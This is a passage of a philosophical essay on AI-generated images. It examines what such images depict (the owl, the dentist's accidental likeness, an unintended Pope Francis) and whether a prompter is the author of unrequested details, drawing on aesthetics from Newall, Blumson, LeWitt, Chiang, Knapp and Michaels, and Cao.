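- The features. Parmigianino's *Madonna with the Long Neck* doesn't say that Mary had an unusually long neck.

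A picture can leave some of these open. A viewer can understand Renoir's painting of a dance at the Moulin de la Galette without knowing who the dancers are.

It can be hard to tell which features of a generated image belong to the thing it depicts. Suppose the official at the Cascadia press conference appears with six fingers on one hand. The image could depict a man with an extra finger or an ordinary man with a badly rendered hand. If it were a photograph, the man would have six fingers, and if it were a painting, we would ask what the painter meant.

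### A tumour Rembrandt may not have noticed

Rembrandt probably used his companion, Hendrickje Stoffels, as the model for his *Bathsheba* of 1654. Several medical researchers have diagnosed cancer, tuberculosis or an inflammation from the shape of the left breast in the painting. If Stoffels did have cancer, Rembrandt seems to have depicted a tumour without intending to, which would refute the intentional standard.

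Newall replies that Rembrandt depicted a shape that happens to be typical of a tumour. Painters work partly from memory and imagination, leave things out and improve on what they see, so a painting is a poor guide to anything its painter didn't mean to convey. A doctor who had to diagnose a patient from a layperson's snapshot or drawing would choose the snapshot.

Photographs are harder for the intentional standard because they can depict things nobody meant to photograph. If a relative's head bobs up in front of the lens, or a dropped camera photographs a shoe, the picture still seems to depict the head or the shoe. Robert Hopkins, whose theory of experienced resemblance also includes an intentional standard, appeals to the camera's designers, who intended it to depict whatever it was pointing at. Newall finds this implausible because children understand accidental snapshots without knowing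 what Louis Daguerre wrote in his patent. They would presumably understand them the same way if Daguerre had only wanted to help people depict what they meant to depict.

Dominic Lopes proposes a different standard, the source of the information in the picture. For a photograph, this is whatever was in front of the camera. For an illustration of Don Quixote, it is the collection of information in Cervantes's novel, which readers make believe is true of a real man. Newall's counterexample is the Libyan Sibyl on the Sistine Chapel ceiling, whom Michelangelo based on drawings of a male model. The fresco probably carries information about that man's build, but it would be absurd to call it a picture of him.

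Newall then proposes that what either kind of picture depicts depends on the information its method of making can reliably convey about its subject. Painting reliably conveys only what the painter means to convey, so the standard for paintings is the painter's intention. Photographs have a causal standard because photography reliably conveys what was in front of the camera. By this rule, the pictures do not depict Stoffels's tumour or Michelangelo's model, but they do depict the relative's head.

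Newall doesn't think this rule is logically necessary. He imagines a society whose photographers take pictures at random and file the prints by what they look like. When one of them wants a picture of a horse, he picks a print from the horse file and titles it "Horse", even if the camera was pointing at a cloud. Newall thinks no real society does this because photographs would lose their value as documents.

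But this is close to how people use image generators. They run a prompt with many seeds, keep what looks right and give it a title. Doing so loses no record of a real scene, because the output never recorded one. Newall wrote before the current generators and set digitally manipulated pictures aside, but his reasoning suggests that generated images should have an intentional standard, at least when somebody selects and titles them.

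### Pierini and Masotti

In *Deepfakes and depiction*, Francesco Pierini argues that a deepfake depicts its subject only insofar as its creator intends it to, because making one involves about as much intentional control as drawing or painting. He extends the claim to images from generators such as DALL-E.

The premise about control is convincing for a face swap, whose maker picks both the face and the video, but less so for a picture made from a short prompt. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022) gives the example of "A robot and its pet in a tree", which leaves open the type of pet, the viewpoint and the visual style. A painter would have to choose a cat or a parrot, for example, before painting the pet, but someone typing the prompt can get a picture without making that choice.

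Masotti argues that generated images are strong counterexamples to the intentional standard, the view that a picture can depict an object only if its maker had a relevant intention about that object. A counterexample must depict something about which nobody had such an intention. Four cases show how far generated images meet this condition.

Suppose the prompt doesn't say what kind of pet the robot has, and the pet comes out as a cat. The image surely depicts a cat, although the user didn't ask for one. A defender of the intentional standard can answer with a story about the Greek painter Apelles, who couldn't get the foam on a horse's mouth right and threw his sponge at the painting in frustration. The sponge left just the mark he wanted. Blumson says the painting depicts foam because Apelles then chose to leave the mark alone. A user who sees the cat and keeps the image has made much the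 same choice.

This works less well for details that the user doesn't notice. Suppose there is a small owl on a branch behind the robot, and a friend points it out a week later. It would be odd to say that the image began to depict an owl when the friend spoke. The defender could say that the user had a broad intention all along for viewers to see whatever they ordinarily would in the image. This isn't absurd, since Blumson stresses that the relevant intentions are usually tacit, like those involved in walking. But if the intention is this broad, the viewers decide what the image depicts. The image of the press conference would also depict the official with six fingers, unless a more specific wish for a normal man overrides the broad intention.

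Lopes's standard does better with the cat and the owl. Newall, developing it, says that a painter who works from imagination relies on an ability to recognise things, and that this ability comes from things the painter has seen. The generator's owl similarly comes from the owls in its training pictures. But on Lopes's account an invented individual also needs somebody to pretend that the information is true of it, and no one did that for the owl. Newall's own rule seems to give the wrong answer, that the image doesn't depict the owl, because the owl conveys nothing reliable about what the user wanted or about any real branch.

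A dentist in Leeds discovers that the official in the generated image of the press conference happens to have his face. If no picture of him was in the training data, the image resembles him without depicting him, as in the ant's case. Newall notes that a portrait may likewise resemble its sitter's identical twin without depicting the twin. The intentional standard gives the same answer about the dentist.

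Lopes's standard becomes awkward if the dentist's holiday photographs were in the training data. The dentist is then one source of the face, but so are thousands of other people, and it would be strange to say that the image depicts them all. The case of Michelangelo's model is a good precedent for saying it depicts none of them.

Suppose the generator has returned a near copy of one of those holiday photographs. Every feature of the face comes from the dentist, and the output is more like a bad photocopy of his picture than a portrait of a twin. Many people would now say that it depicts him, though the user has never heard of him. Under Newall's rule, the answer depends on how the method is described, and the rule doesn't specify which description to use. Generating images from prompts rarely conveys what a particular private person looks like, whereas reproducing a memorised photograph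 nearly always does.

The dentist's patients can't easily tell the two situations apart. In the first experiment in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, the researchers used ChatGPT to make faces of people who don't exist. Participants correctly identified only about 20% of these faces as synthetic and 62% of real photographs as real.

**A named person in an invented scene.** *What you see is not what you get anymore* lists well-known examples, including Pope Francis in a Balenciaga puffer jacket and Vladimir Putin behind prison bars. If the maker of the first image typed the pope's name, then the image depicts Francis, because the maker intended viewers to see him, they do see him, and the information about his face came from photographs of him. Newall's rule gives the same result, since generators respond fairly reliably to very famous names.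 The image depicts Francis even though the jacket is invented, just as David's painting of Napoleon's coronation depicts Napoleon's mother, who did not attend.

The views differ on a slightly changed case. Suppose the prompt was "an elderly pope in a white puffer jacket", and the generator produced Francis because he was the pope in so many of its training pictures. The user doesn't recognise him and posts the image as a picture of a made-up pope. Nobody intended it to show Francis, but photographs of him explain the likeness, whereas the ant's likeness was a coincidence. This looks like a better counterexample to the intentional standard than the owl, because a broad intention to show whatever viewers ordinarily see isn't an intention about Francis. A defender of the standard could still say that the image depicts an invented pope with Francis's face, as the fresco depicts a Sibyl with a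 young man's shoulders. The comparison is fair, but Michelangelo knew whose shoulders they were and chose to use them for someone else, while the user doesn't know that the face is Francis's.

A prompt can also name a person whose appearance the generator has no information about. If a user types a neighbour's name and gets a stranger's face, the picture doesn't seem to be of the neighbour, even though the user intended it to be. Blumson deals with such failures by requiring the intention to be *successful*. A scribble doesn't depict a mountain landscape in Tibet just because someone sincerely believes that it resembles one and will make others think of one.

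When nobody knows what a person looked like, it is less clear what makes an image depict them. No one can compare the Libyan Sibyl's face with the fresco, and naming her seems to be enough. If so, a generated face captioned as Venus, the girl who died aboard the *Recovery*, would also depict her, though it could resemble her only by luck. That makes Saidiya Hartman's refusal to supply a face look wiser, since an invented face would count as a picture of the girl but give no information about how she looked.

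A program that writes its own prompts might produce a picture of a ruined town that nobody ever sees.

Blumson discusses two similar cases. In one, a dropped Polaroid camera photographs its owner's foot and develops a print that nobody ever notices. In the other, a random collision of materials in space forms a working camera, which takes pictures at regular intervals. He accepts the counterintuitive conclusion that these photographs don't depict anything. They are only natural representations, like footprints, because the objects in front of the camera caused them. The file with the ruined town isn't even a natural representation, because no such town caused it. Blumson sees no grounds for saying that anything is represented when there is neither an intention nor a causal connection.

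But somebody set up the program, and that person may have had an intention about whoever might open the files. Blumson allows for such intentions, using the example of a pirate who expects to dig up his own treasure and burn the map, but draws it for his heirs in case he dies first. The map depicts the island even if no heir ever sees it. Similarly, an operator who wants pictures of disasters intends that anyone who opens a file should see a disaster. That intention can explain why an image depicts ruins, but not why it depicts the church tower among them. The explanation also becomes less plausible as more programs come between the operator and the image, for instance if one of them decides what the pictures should be about.

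The ant's sentence suggests another answer, because "Churchill wins" has a meaning in English even if the ant meant nothing by it. Blumson compares this with marks that have a standard meaning in a system of pictures, so the ant's trail might contain a standard caricature of Churchill. If that is right, the unopened file could show a ruined town even if nobody has used it to show anything, just as a sentence has a meaning even if nobody has read it. The file would have general content, and perhaps singular content if it included a very famous face, but it wouldn't show Cascadia in 2001.

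### Three ways out

Masotti considers three responses to the counterexamples and finds none of them satisfactory.

The most direct response is to adopt a theory of depiction that doesn't depend on intention. Masotti argues that generated images are serious counterexamples to these theories too, in addition to the problems they already had. Suppose a generated image of an official at a press conference looks like a real dentist. If viewers' recognition were enough for depiction, the image would depict the dentist even if the likeness was pure chance. If the sources of the information were enough, it might depict everyone whose features went into the face.

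Another response is to look for the relevant intention somewhere other than in the user. Masotti considers several versions and doubts that they are plausible. One obvious candidate is the intention of the generator's designers, by analogy with the camera designers in Hopkins's account. They presumably intend the software to show what the prompt describes. That accounts for the robot but not for the owl, which nobody described. If they instead intend the software to show whatever viewers will see, their intention is as broad as the one attributed to the user and has the same faults.

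What an image depicts could also depend on the intention that a sensible viewer *would* attribute to a maker, whether or not anyone had it. This works for the owl only if the viewer doesn't know how the image was made, because a viewer who knows that the prompt didn't mention an owl has no reason to think anyone intended one. But if the judgments of uninformed viewers count, a stain that looks enough like a picture would also count as one.

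Masotti's remaining option, the one with awkward implications for ethics, is that generated images depict nothing.

Terrone separates kinds, individuals, standpoints and features, so each could be settled in a different way. Perhaps ordinary recognition is enough to settle that there is an owl in the tree, while it takes a name, a caption or a close causal link to settle that the man in the jacket is Francis. The place and year would nearly always come from someone's words. This view gives sensible answers in most of the cases above. Recognition alone doesn't make something a picture, since people also recognise horses in stains, which aren't pictures of horses. Terrone regards a picture as an artefact consisting of a marked surface and a standard of correctness. Unlike damp walls, generators are built to produce surfaces for others to see things in. The designers' intention would then explain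 why the output is a picture, without having to explain each thing in it.

The mixed answer is untidy, and the near copy of the dentist's photograph shows that "a close causal link" needs a better definition. Accepting the mixed answer also means rejecting Pierini's claim that a deepfake depicts its subject only to the extent that its creator intends it to. His claim about communication can still be true, because what someone tells people with an image still depends on what they intend.

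### "Of" Marx and "about" Marx

Before publishing the argument about Lincoln's funny hat, the philosopher P. D. Magnus tried out another way of classifying generated images in a blog post, *Can AI let me see Karl Marx* (2022). His example was an image that Midjourney produced from the prompt "Karl Marx with funny hat". He suggested that a generated image merely resembles Marx ("it evokes him without invoking him"), whereas a photograph is *of* Marx and a painted portrait is *about* him.

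A photograph depicts Marx because light reflected off him formed the image, and a portrait depicts him because the painter knows who he is and intends to depict him. Magnus thought that Midjourney had neither connection to Marx, because it only reacts to the words "Karl Marx", whereas people know that the words name a person.

He added in a footnote that he wasn't sure he was happy with this move. One reader commented that the person who writes the prompt does the invoking. The reader argued that the image could have been about anything until the prompt narrowed the possibilities, and that the user then chose the result that suited the purpose, as a fashion photographer directs a model and selects from the shots. Magnus answered that this was a matter of degree, and that he was more comfortable calling the user's contribution artistic the more choices the user made. Another reader pointed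 out that people had written the labels on the training pictures, directly or indirectly. Magnus agreed that any aboutness is "provided at the edges by human language and intention".

That concession leaves little of the claim that generated images in general merely resemble people. A user who types Marx's name once and keeps the first result has made an image about Marx, because the name picks him out from everyone else, just as it does when a child writes "Marx" under a bad drawing of a bearded man. The distinction between "of" and "about" is still useful, though one picture can be both. A photograph of an actor playing Marx is of the actor and about Marx. Magnus leaves depiction aside in his 2023 paper and doesn't repeat the three-way split. The link he found there between the generated portrait and Lincoln's real face is a faint version of what makes a photograph *of* someone. A generated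 image does merely resemble the dentist if his pictures were never in the training data.

### If the images depict nothing

The view that generated images depict nothing seems defensible, at most, for images that no one has used yet. Applied to all generated images, it has the odd consequence that a pencil tracing of the robot and the cat would depict a robot and a cat while the original depicted nothing. It also fits badly with found objects. Blumson describes an artist who displays a piece of driftwood so that people will see a spade in it. He thinks the driftwood then depicts a spade because of the artist's intention, although the sea shaped it. If driftwood can become a depiction this way, it is hard to see why an image that someone has chosen and captioned can't.

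The ethical consequences are more serious. Suppose a man types the name of a former partner, uploads her photograph, generates a sexual image and sends it to her colleagues. She complains that he has sent round a picture of her. On the view that generated images depict nothing, her complaint is literally false, and a workplace rule against sharing degrading pictures "depicting" colleagues wouldn't apply to the image.

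A defender of the view can say that she still has a good complaint on other grounds, such as that the man has told people something false about her. Hyska raises a related, broader worry in *The politics of past and future*, arguing that synthetic media reduce people's ability to show one another things, even though they may add to the ways of telling. But her complaint can't be only about falsehood. If the man had labelled the image "AI-generated", the colleagues might have believed nothing false, and she would still have been degraded in front of them. People object for the same reason to obscene cartoons of themselves, which nobody mistakes for records of real events.

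The defender might reply that the man wronged her by having an image made in which her colleagues would see her, and sending it to them for that purpose. That describes the wrong well, but it also nearly meets Wollheim's definition of depiction, because people can see her in the image and the man intends them to. A defender who accepts this description no longer denies that the image depicts her in the sense that matters to her complaint.

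The dentist would be in a different position if his face turned up by chance in a degrading image. His patients might recognise him, and the embarrassment could be just as bad, but the person who posted the image hadn't aimed it at anyone. On most of the views above, it doesn't depict him. He still has a good reason to ask for its removal, because the image harms him when people think it shows him, even if they are wrong. If the poster reads his message and leaves the image up, they are choosing to keep displaying it, even though the likeness is accidental.

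## Whether someone can author an image whose details they did not choose

Keeping the dentist's accidental likeness online doesn't make anyone its author, but it is less clear whether typing a prompt makes someone the author of the resulting image. Suppose a user enters "Press photograph of a flooded street in a small coastal town after an earthquake, overcast morning, two rescue workers wading", gets four outputs and keeps the third. In it, a child's red bicycle leans against a lamp post with water up to the pedals. The bicycle is the first thing people mention and the main reason they find the picture sad, but the user never asked for it.

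Authorship might require causing the work, intending it, controlling its features or selecting it from alternatives. The user caused the image to exist, but so did the engineers who kept the data centre running, and nobody calls them its authors. Intending a work means aiming to produce it, while controlling its features means being able to make them turn out as one wants. A gambler who throws a die hoping for a six intends the six but doesn't control it. The user could have controlled the bicycle's colour by asking for a blue one, but nobody can exercise control over a feature they haven't thought of. Selecting a work means choosing it from things that already exist, as a curator does.

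Intending to make some picture is also different from intending it to show or mean something in particular. You can intend to buy a friend a present before deciding what to buy. The user intended to make a picture of a flooded street, and perhaps one that would move people, without intending it to move them by showing a bicycle.

The argument against the user is short:

1. The author of an image must have intended most of its expressive features, the ones that give it its mood, emphasis and point.
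2. The user did not intend most of the expressive features of this image.
3. So the user is not its author.

The second premise is easier to defend. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) compares a prompt to the starting condition of a random process. The prompt "Seascape, Turner style" can produce different images, and those three words do not determine the differences between them.

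The user may still have kept the third output because of the bicycle, as Apelles kept the mark his sponge left, and so intend the published picture to have a bicycle in it. But a newspaper's picture editor who picks a photograph for its bicycle has the same intention and doesn't become the photographer. Even if the output has no other author, choosing it doesn't make the user the author of the bicycle, just as someone who picks a pebble off a beach for its stripe is not the author of the stripe.

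The first premise is harder to defend, because a good deal of art seems to break it.

### Torn paper and a zeppelin

Around 1916 Hans Arp, a founder of the Dada movement, reportedly began making collages by dropping torn pieces of paper onto a sheet and pasting them where they landed. The pieces in the best-known one are spaced well enough to raise doubts about this account. If he did work this way, he did not intend the position of any piece, though the positions are most of what a viewer sees.

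Arielli, in *AI-aesthetics and the artificial author*, describes a view on which the Dadaist is the author because he decided to start the process, whatever chance then produced. This seems too generous, since it would make someone who kicks a stone down a hill the author of the landslide. Arp has a better defence, because he intended one of the main expressive features of his collages, which is that nobody placed the pieces. He made this part of what they express by giving them titles that mention the laws of chance. The user can't easily use this defence, because the picture is sad only if viewers imagine that a child left the bicycle there.

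Jackson Pollock can't have planned each drop in his drip paintings, but he watched the paint land and adjusted his next movement, and he said that he could control its flow. The paintings are therefore less of a problem for the premise than they seem. According to Anscomb's *On the Significance of Automaticity in Image-Making Practices* (2019), the philosopher Catharine Abell holds that artists have intentional control over a work's features if they know which actions will produce those features and can perform them. Pollock arguably meets this condition for the density and direction of his lines. The user meets it for the flood and the rescue workers named in the prompt, but not for anything the prompt left open.

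Anscomb thinks the test is too strict. She cites the philosopher Berys Gaut's principle that creative people cannot know precisely, in advance, both what they are aiming at and how to achieve it. In her view, artists need only broad goals, which they revise as they go and may carry out through assistants, machines or chance. This seems right about artists, but it doesn't show that every user is an author. Gaut's principle is about what artists know in advance. A painter who starts without knowing how the picture will turn out has usually looked hard at every part of it by the end, whereas the user might post the flooded street without ever noticing the bicycle.

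A user who keeps revising is closer to Pollock, at least if the software changes only one part of the picture. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) tested an editor with adjustable controls that AI had composed. Participants generally described the results as partly their own and partly the software's. They saw their authorship in directing and refining the AI's contribution and in being able to decide what stayed in the image, and one called the software's help "a task I assign".

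Photography is the comparison that best supports the user's claim to authorship. William Henry Fox Talbot, one of its inventors, remarked in the 1840s that photographers often discover long afterwards that they have recorded an inscription or a distant clock face they never noticed. He is still considered the author of his photographs. Anscomb gives the example of Vera Lutter, who photographed a zeppelin at Friedrichshafen in Germany in August 1999, using a room-sized pinhole camera and a four-day exposure. The zeppelin was away on tests for two of those days, so it came out translucent. Lutter had not fully anticipated this, but it fit her aim of recording the place as it changed.

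These cases suggest that the first premise is false as it stands. An unplanned detail can belong to an artist's work if the artist's aim called for details of that sort. Lutter's aim explains why a half-present zeppelin is a success and not a ruined exposure. The user's aim allowed for a bicycle, but it equally allowed for a dog, a shop sign or nothing at all, so it explains very little about why the picture works.

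Anscomb also discusses Christy Mag Uidhir, who argues that photography is not an art form by itself because a photograph can be made without anyone being responsible for it, for instance when an infant presses the shutter. Anscomb replies that drawings include architects' plans as well as works of art, and that we have to ask what the maker was doing. If she is right, two identical pictures of the flooded street could differ in authorship because one person typed a prompt and another spent a month getting the bicycle into place.

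People's own sense of authorship is a poor guide to whether they authored an image. In *Exploring Instant Photography using Generative AI* (2026), participants used a camera-like device that generated its pictures. They all pointed it, chose a model, gave a prompt and pressed a button, but how much they felt like the author depended on their expectations and how much control they thought they had. Those with looser expectations could fit the software's interpretation to their prompt after seeing the picture. A user who does this may sincerely claim to have intended a detail that the software chose, such as a bicycle.

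Sol LeWitt's wall drawings look even more like prompting. *Wall Drawing 118* (1971) is a written instruction to place fifty points at random over a wall, evenly distributed, and connect them all with straight lines. Other people draw the 1,225 lines, and LeWitt didn't choose where any of them go. It seems inconsistent to call LeWitt an author and say that someone who types a prompt of similar length is not one.

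But any correct execution is equally *Wall Drawing 118*, so LeWitt is the author of what the executions have in common. By the same reasoning, the user is the author of what all the outputs of the prompt have in common, which is a flooded street with two people wading under a grey sky. The bicycle isn't part of that. (Harold Cohen could claim more for the plants that AARON drew, because he wrote the rules for their leaves.)

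Marcel Duchamp chose even less about his readymades. In 1915 he bought a snow shovel, signed it and called it *In Advance of the Broken Arm*. He selected the shovel but controlled none of its features, so he is the author of an artwork but not of the shovel's design. A user who exhibited the flooded street under a well-chosen title might likewise be the author of the exhibit but not of the image. That would satisfy a conceptual artist, but probably not someone who wants credit for details such as the bicycle.

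### The prior's ultramarine

A critic could object that these comparisons give the prompter too much credit, and that a prompt is closer to a commission. In 1485 the prior of a foundling hospital in Florence ordered an *Adoration of the Magi* from Domenico Ghirlandaio. The contract required him to follow a particular drawing and to use ultramarine worth about four florins an ounce. People still credit the painting to Ghirlandaio rather than the prior, even though few prompts are as exacting as that contract.

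Anscomb's division of labour helps to explain why. She distinguishes between originating the idea for a work, deciding its important features and how to achieve them, and physically making it. One person can do all three. Jeff Koons is the author of the works his assistants make under his direction, because he makes those decisions. Patrons might not, since they may be unable to imagine how anyone could carry out what they have ordered. A user who types twenty words and accepts the result is much more like the prior than like Koons.

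The commission reply does not depend on finding someone to take Ghirlandaio's place. If the software and its developers were not authors either, that would not make the user the author, just as the prior would not have become the painter if Ghirlandaio had produced the panel while sleepwalking.

The reply gets weaker as the user does more. A patron who stood behind the painter for a month and had every face repainted would start to look like a co-author. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) cites research by Formosa and colleagues which found that people give creators less credit the more outside help they get, and that this does not depend entirely on whether the help comes from a person or from AI. People apparently judge prompting somewhat like relying on another person's help.

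### Counting choices

A user's contribution is hard to measure, but Chiang (2024), in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, suggests counting choices. "Art is something that results from making a lot of choices," he writes, in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes. He estimates that a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices and a hundred-word prompt contains about a hundred, so the program has to fill in the rest. He applied the idea to pictures in Michigan Public's *Writer Ted Chiang on AI and grappling with big ideas* (2024), describing how a short prompt yields a highly detailed image.

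One can put rough numbers on this in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. The figures that follow are back-of-the-envelope arithmetic, not published measurements. At ten bits a word, the twenty-word prompt carries about 200 bits. Choosing one of four outputs adds

$$\log_2 4 = 2 \text{ bits.}$$

A compressed image might take up 125 kilobytes, which is a million bits. The user's share of the total is then

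$$\frac{200 + 2}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.02\%.$$

Picking the best of a thousand outputs instead of four would add only about eight bits. This supports the second premise of the argument against the user, that most of what is in the picture did not come from them.

But 0.02% is not the user's share of the authorship. A photographer who chooses among a thousand directions to point a camera, and among the 36,000 tenths of a second in an hour, supplies about 25 bits, far fewer than the user did. Someone who fills a canvas with black and white squares by tossing a coin for each can supply a million bits and express nothing. If the user added film grain to the flooded street, the file would get bigger and the user's share of the bits would fall, although the picture would show the same thing. And if the user had typed a random ten-digit seed, it would have added another 33 bits, about as much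 as three words of the prompt, even though the user would have had no idea what it would do.

The user's share also depends on what one compares the picture with. Anyone who has the generator can rebuild the image exactly from the prompt, the seed and the settings. With a 32-bit seed and standard settings, that takes 232 bits. The prompt supplies 200 of them, and choosing among four seeds arguably accounts for another two, so the user's share is now about 87%, even though the user's work is the same.

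Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, developed a careful version of such a measure for text. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a language model would write the text $y$ without being given anything, and $p(y \mid x)$ the probability that it would write $y$ given the human input $x$. The information in the text is $I(y) = -\log p(y)$, and what remains once the input is known is $I(y \mid x) = -\log p(y \mid x)$. The human contribution is the part of the information that the input accounts for:

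$$\phi = \frac{I(y) - I(y \mid x)}{I(y)}$$

The scores fell as expected when the input shrank from a full poem for the model to polish, to a summary, to just a title. Human annotators compared 1,500 pairs of texts and agreed with the measure about which had the larger human contribution 95.93% of the time, though the researchers had left out pairs whose scores were close. The measure seems to work as intended, but it would give a high score to someone who pasted in another person's poem and asked for light polishing, because it tracks how much information the user supplied regardless of whose it was.

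Chiang himself allows that someone who uses a program to write a novel could perhaps make enough choices to deserve to be called its author. His example, quoted in *A.I. and Art*, is a program that needs a hundred thousand words of prompts to produce a novel of the same length. He doubts that companies want to sell such a program. Wong (2024) replies in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* that AI art is real, though not revolutionary.

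### A poem left by the waves

The first premise may seem attractive because a picture's meaning appears to need someone who meant it. On this view, if the bicycle means something about a missing child, someone must have put it there to mean that, and that person is the author. Literary critics have argued for decades about whether meaning works this way.

Wimsatt and Beardsley (1954), in *The Intentional Fallacy*, accept that a poem is not produced by accident and that the poet's mind causes it, but deny that the poet's intention is the standard for judging it. Their best example is John Donne's line "Moving of th'earth brings harmes and feares". A critic who knew about Donne's interest in the new astronomy took this to be about the earth's motion round the sun. Wimsatt and Beardsley answer that the earth's orbit is smooth and regular, while the poem describes a violent event that is over,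 since people are already reckoning up what it did. The words therefore fit an earthquake, regardless of Donne's interest in astronomy.

The same reasoning can apply to the flooded street. If the user later revealed that the prompt was meant to produce something hopeful, the picture would still be bleak. But Donne remains the author of his poem even when critics interpret it without consulting him, so Wimsatt and Beardsley's view still allows works to have authors. It weakens the first premise in a different way, because if intention doesn't fix a work's meaning, it is less obvious that an author must have intended that meaning.

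The French critic Roland Barthes went further in his 1967 essay "The Death of the Author". *Creating with AI* (Pușcașu, 2024) explains that Barthes thought a text has no single meaning sent by an "author-god", and that its unity lies with the reader. He described a text as a space in which "a variety of writings, none of them original, blend and clash". He meant all writing, but the description could also fit a diffusion model, and several scholars have made the connection. If Barthes was right, the user of an image generator has no less claim to authorship than a novelist, so saying that the user is not the author doesn't distinguish generated images from novels.

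Michel Foucault asked what people use authors for. Pușcașu summarises his answer, the "author-function", as a role that an author's name plays in how a society handles certain texts, and says it doesn't simply refer to a real individual. Critics use the name to vouch for quality and to group texts that share ideas and a style. The username Arctic_Chilean partly plays this role for the solar-storm series. Viewers can tell from it that the pictures belong together and come from someone who called the event a "what-if", and they could do so even if a program had planned every picture. Foucault's idea can therefore explain why people want a name for a series of images, but it doesn't establish whether the person behind the name deserves credit for them.

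The American critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels go to the opposite extreme in "Against Theory" (1982). They imagine someone on a beach who sees a wave recede and leave a poem by Wordsworth in the sand. Either something capable of intentions wrote the poem, they argue, or it is an accident. If it is an accident, the marks only resemble words and mean nothing, because the meaning of a text is what its author intended. By this reasoning, if nobody intended the bicycle, it only resembles an expressive detail, and people who find it sad are mistaken.

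Hobbs (1988), in *Against Confusion*, has the opposite intuition about the beach, but admits that the example is too far-fetched for either intuition to count for much, so he offers ordinary examples instead. The New York Times once reported that the Pioneer 10 spacecraft carried a message in the form of a "plague". Assuming this was a misprint for "plaque", nobody intended it, but readers had to understand the sentence to enjoy it. In another example, someone types 1129.35 − 959.47 into a pocket calculator and reads 169.88. The user is not the author of that answer and may be surprised by it, and the designers never thought about this particular calculation. Yet the answer has a meaning, and a person who copies it onto a tax return becomes legally responsible for it.

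Knapp and Michaels could reply that the calculator's designers did intend the display to show the right answer to any sum. That general intention might be enough to give the digits a meaning. But nobody would say the designers authored "169.88", so an intention can be specific enough for meaning and too general for authorship. The reply saves their view of meaning, but it also implies that we can't conclude a picture has an author just because it means something.

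The dispute continues. Bewes's *What if?* responds to an essay Michaels published in December 2025, and argues that intentions contribute to a work's meaning without determining it. One of Bewes's examples is Toni Morrison's argument that the history of African Americans can be read in the works of Poe, Cather and Hemingway, whatever those writers intended. A critic could similarly read the red bicycle as a cliché of disaster photography, in which a child's belongings stand in for the child. That would be a real discovery about the pictures people take and share. Knapp and Michaels could still say that the bicycle is evidence of the cliché, as smoke is evidence of fire, and not a statement by anyone.

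Hypothetical intentionalism is a compromise between these views. It holds that a work means what a well-informed audience would most reasonably take its author to have intended, even if the real author intended something else. Arielli discusses a similar idea from literary theory, the "implied author", which is the personality that readers infer from the choice of words and details. He suggests that people can respond to a generated work as if somebody had intended it, even when they know nobody did.

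Under hypothetical intentionalism, the meaning of the flooded street picture depends on who viewers imagine made it. If they imagine a photographer who waded past forty front doors and stopped at the bicycle, the picture is tender and observant. If they imagine someone at a desk typing a twenty-word prompt, they have no reason to think that person meant anything by the bicycle. Viewers can interpret the picture by imagining the photographer, which gives it a better meaning, but that photographer never existed, and the user hasn't earned credit for the photographer's imagined choices.

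### A cat in boots

The philosopher Derek Matravers thinks intention matters for a different reason. Matravers, in *There's no such thing as AI art*, argues that a painting without intention is not art at all, because art connects us to another mind, and that a human artist stakes something on each decision while an AI stakes nothing. His case doesn't depend on the quality of the results. He imagines asking moderately expert judges to rank AI imitations of Agatha Christie, Vivaldi and Titian alongside the real things, and expects the imitations to do just as well. (In an experiment from 1966 that Arielli describes, some participants preferred a computer's imitation of a Mondrian to the original, though they had little or no artistic training.)

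Matravers may be right that nobody can get from a program what they get from Titian, but a person using the program might still supply the missing intention. Matravers himself asks whether Refik Anadol, an artist known for large AI-generated works, used AI as Titian used a paintbrush. "Each decision" is a high standard, since Lutter made no decision about the missing half of her zeppelin. An image can also have an author without being art, as a police photograph does.

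Cao gives the most detailed recent account of what a user would have to do to count as an author. Cao's test is whether a person's judgment and reasons shape how the work develops. It replaces familiar tests such as how much someone did by hand, who had the first idea and who made the final selection. Cao adapts the idea of "meaningful human control", which requires a system to respond to relevant human reasons, to allow for the fact that artists often discover their reasons as they work. The creator's reasons must be able to change in response to what turns up, and the creator must reflect on those changes rather than just absorb the software's tendencies. The reasons must affect what happens next, and the creator must be able to reject the software's direction and start one it hasn't offered. Someone must also understand the system well enough to answer for the key choices.

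In Cao's example, a user asks for "a cat in boots" and gets one, which shows very little about how much the user controlled the picture. If the user then generates fifty more cats and picks a favourite, the software's default style may have shaped the user's taste more than the user has shaped the picture.

This explains well why selection alone is weak evidence of authorship, but chance art and instructions still cause trouble. LeWitt could finish his reasoning before anybody picked up a pencil, and a street photographer may have half a second to think. Cao could answer that their reasons were *capable* of changing, since LeWitt was free to rewrite the instruction. But the user who accepted the third picture was also free to go on, so this answer lets in almost everybody. It may be better to drop the requirement of change over time for works whose point lies in the instruction or the instant.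 (Cao doesn't claim that the conditions are enough for authorship, only that they are important to it.)

The account works best for someone who keeps revising the image. Suppose the user notices the bicycle and realises that the picture is about whoever left it there. The user takes out the rescue workers, because they make the street look safe, then tries the bicycle on its side, decides this is too much, and stands it up again. The software put the bicycle there by accident, but the user's reason for keeping it now explains most of what a viewer sees. That user has a good claim to be the picture's author, and a much better one than somebody who got the same picture on the first try.

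## Who could be the author of a generated image

Suppose the user keeps the first image of the flooded street unchanged, including a child's red bicycle the user didn't request. If the user isn't the author, the author might be the people who built the generator, the artists and photographers whose pictures trained it, or the software. The picture may also have all of them as joint authors, or no author at all.

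The software is the most direct cause of a generated image, but causing an image isn't enough to make something its author, as Moruzzi explains in *Big Tech is wrong*. If she accidentally knocked over some pots of paint in a warehouse, the splashes might look like Jackson Pollock's *Autumn Rhythm*, but nobody would debate whether she was their author.

### The user

Of the possible authors, only the user wanted this picture, or at least one of this kind. The engineers wanted to build a good generator, and the photographers wanted pictures of other streets.

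The user can also adopt the picture. The philosopher René van Woudenberg and two colleagues describe a snail whose trail on a beach happens to read "I love you". Someone who watched the snail make it wouldn't take it for a declaration of love. But if that person's partner then signs her name under it, the words become her declaration. A user who posts the flooded street under their own name does something similar.

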